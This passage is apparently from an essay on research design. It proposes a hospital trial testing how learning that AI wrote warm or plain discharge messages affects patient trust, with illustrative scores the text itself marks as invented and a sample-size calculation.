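| Wuttke and colleagues | No | Yes | The national government |
| Zhang and Nie | Yes | No | Each reply, including what it added to trust in government |
| Kreps and Jakesch | Not separately | Yes | The legislator |
| Cavalier and colleagues | Not separately | Yes | Satisfaction, usefulness and feeling cared for |
| Long and colleagues | No | Yes | The posts and the CDC |
| Prajod and colleagues | No | Yes | The article and a fictional outlet |

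A group of hospitals could run a better trial using the messages it sends to patients after they go home. The trial should exclude bereaved families, whom it might hurt. Patients would agree in advance to take part in research on hospital messages, knowing that researchers would explain some details only at the end. A language model would write every message, and doctors would check the medical advice. Half the messages would be plain, and half would add that the ward team had been thinking of the patient. Half the patients in each group would then learn that a machine had written the message and that nobody on the ward had read it. Six months later, researchers would ask every patient about the message, the nurse named on it and the hospital, with separate questions on competence and good will.

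The trial might produce scores like these for trust in the hospital, which are invented.

| Message | Patients not told | Patients told | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64 | 60 | −4 |
| Warm | 70 | 58 | −12 |

Learning that AI wrote a message lowers trust by 4 points when the message is plain and by 12 points when it is warm. The 4-point drop is the effect of using AI at all. Because AI wrote both kinds of message, the extra 8 points are the effect of discovering that the care was simulated.

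For another group, a nurse who knew the patients could read the warm messages before they were sent, edit them where necessary and agree to take responsibility for them. If these patients still trusted the hospital after learning about the AI, the other patients were probably objecting to the lack of a concerned person rather than to the software. Records of call-bell response times would help show whether the hospital deserved to lose trust, and records of missed appointments would help show whether the loss changed what patients did.

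The size of such a trial may help to explain why nobody has run it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two changes at the usual standard of significance, the trial needs about 4 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)² people in each of its four groups. If *d* is 0.2, that means 784 in each group and more than 3,100 in total. If the effect on trust in the hospital is only half as large, which is plausible for a few messages among many other dealings with it, the total rises to more than 12,500.

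Even a trial of that size would not show whether people had come to trust caring messages from institutions less in general, because patients in every group read the same news and get messages from the same banks and universities. To detect such a change, researchers would have to compare regions where hospitals adopt these tools at different times, and ask people there about hospitals whose staff still write their own letters.
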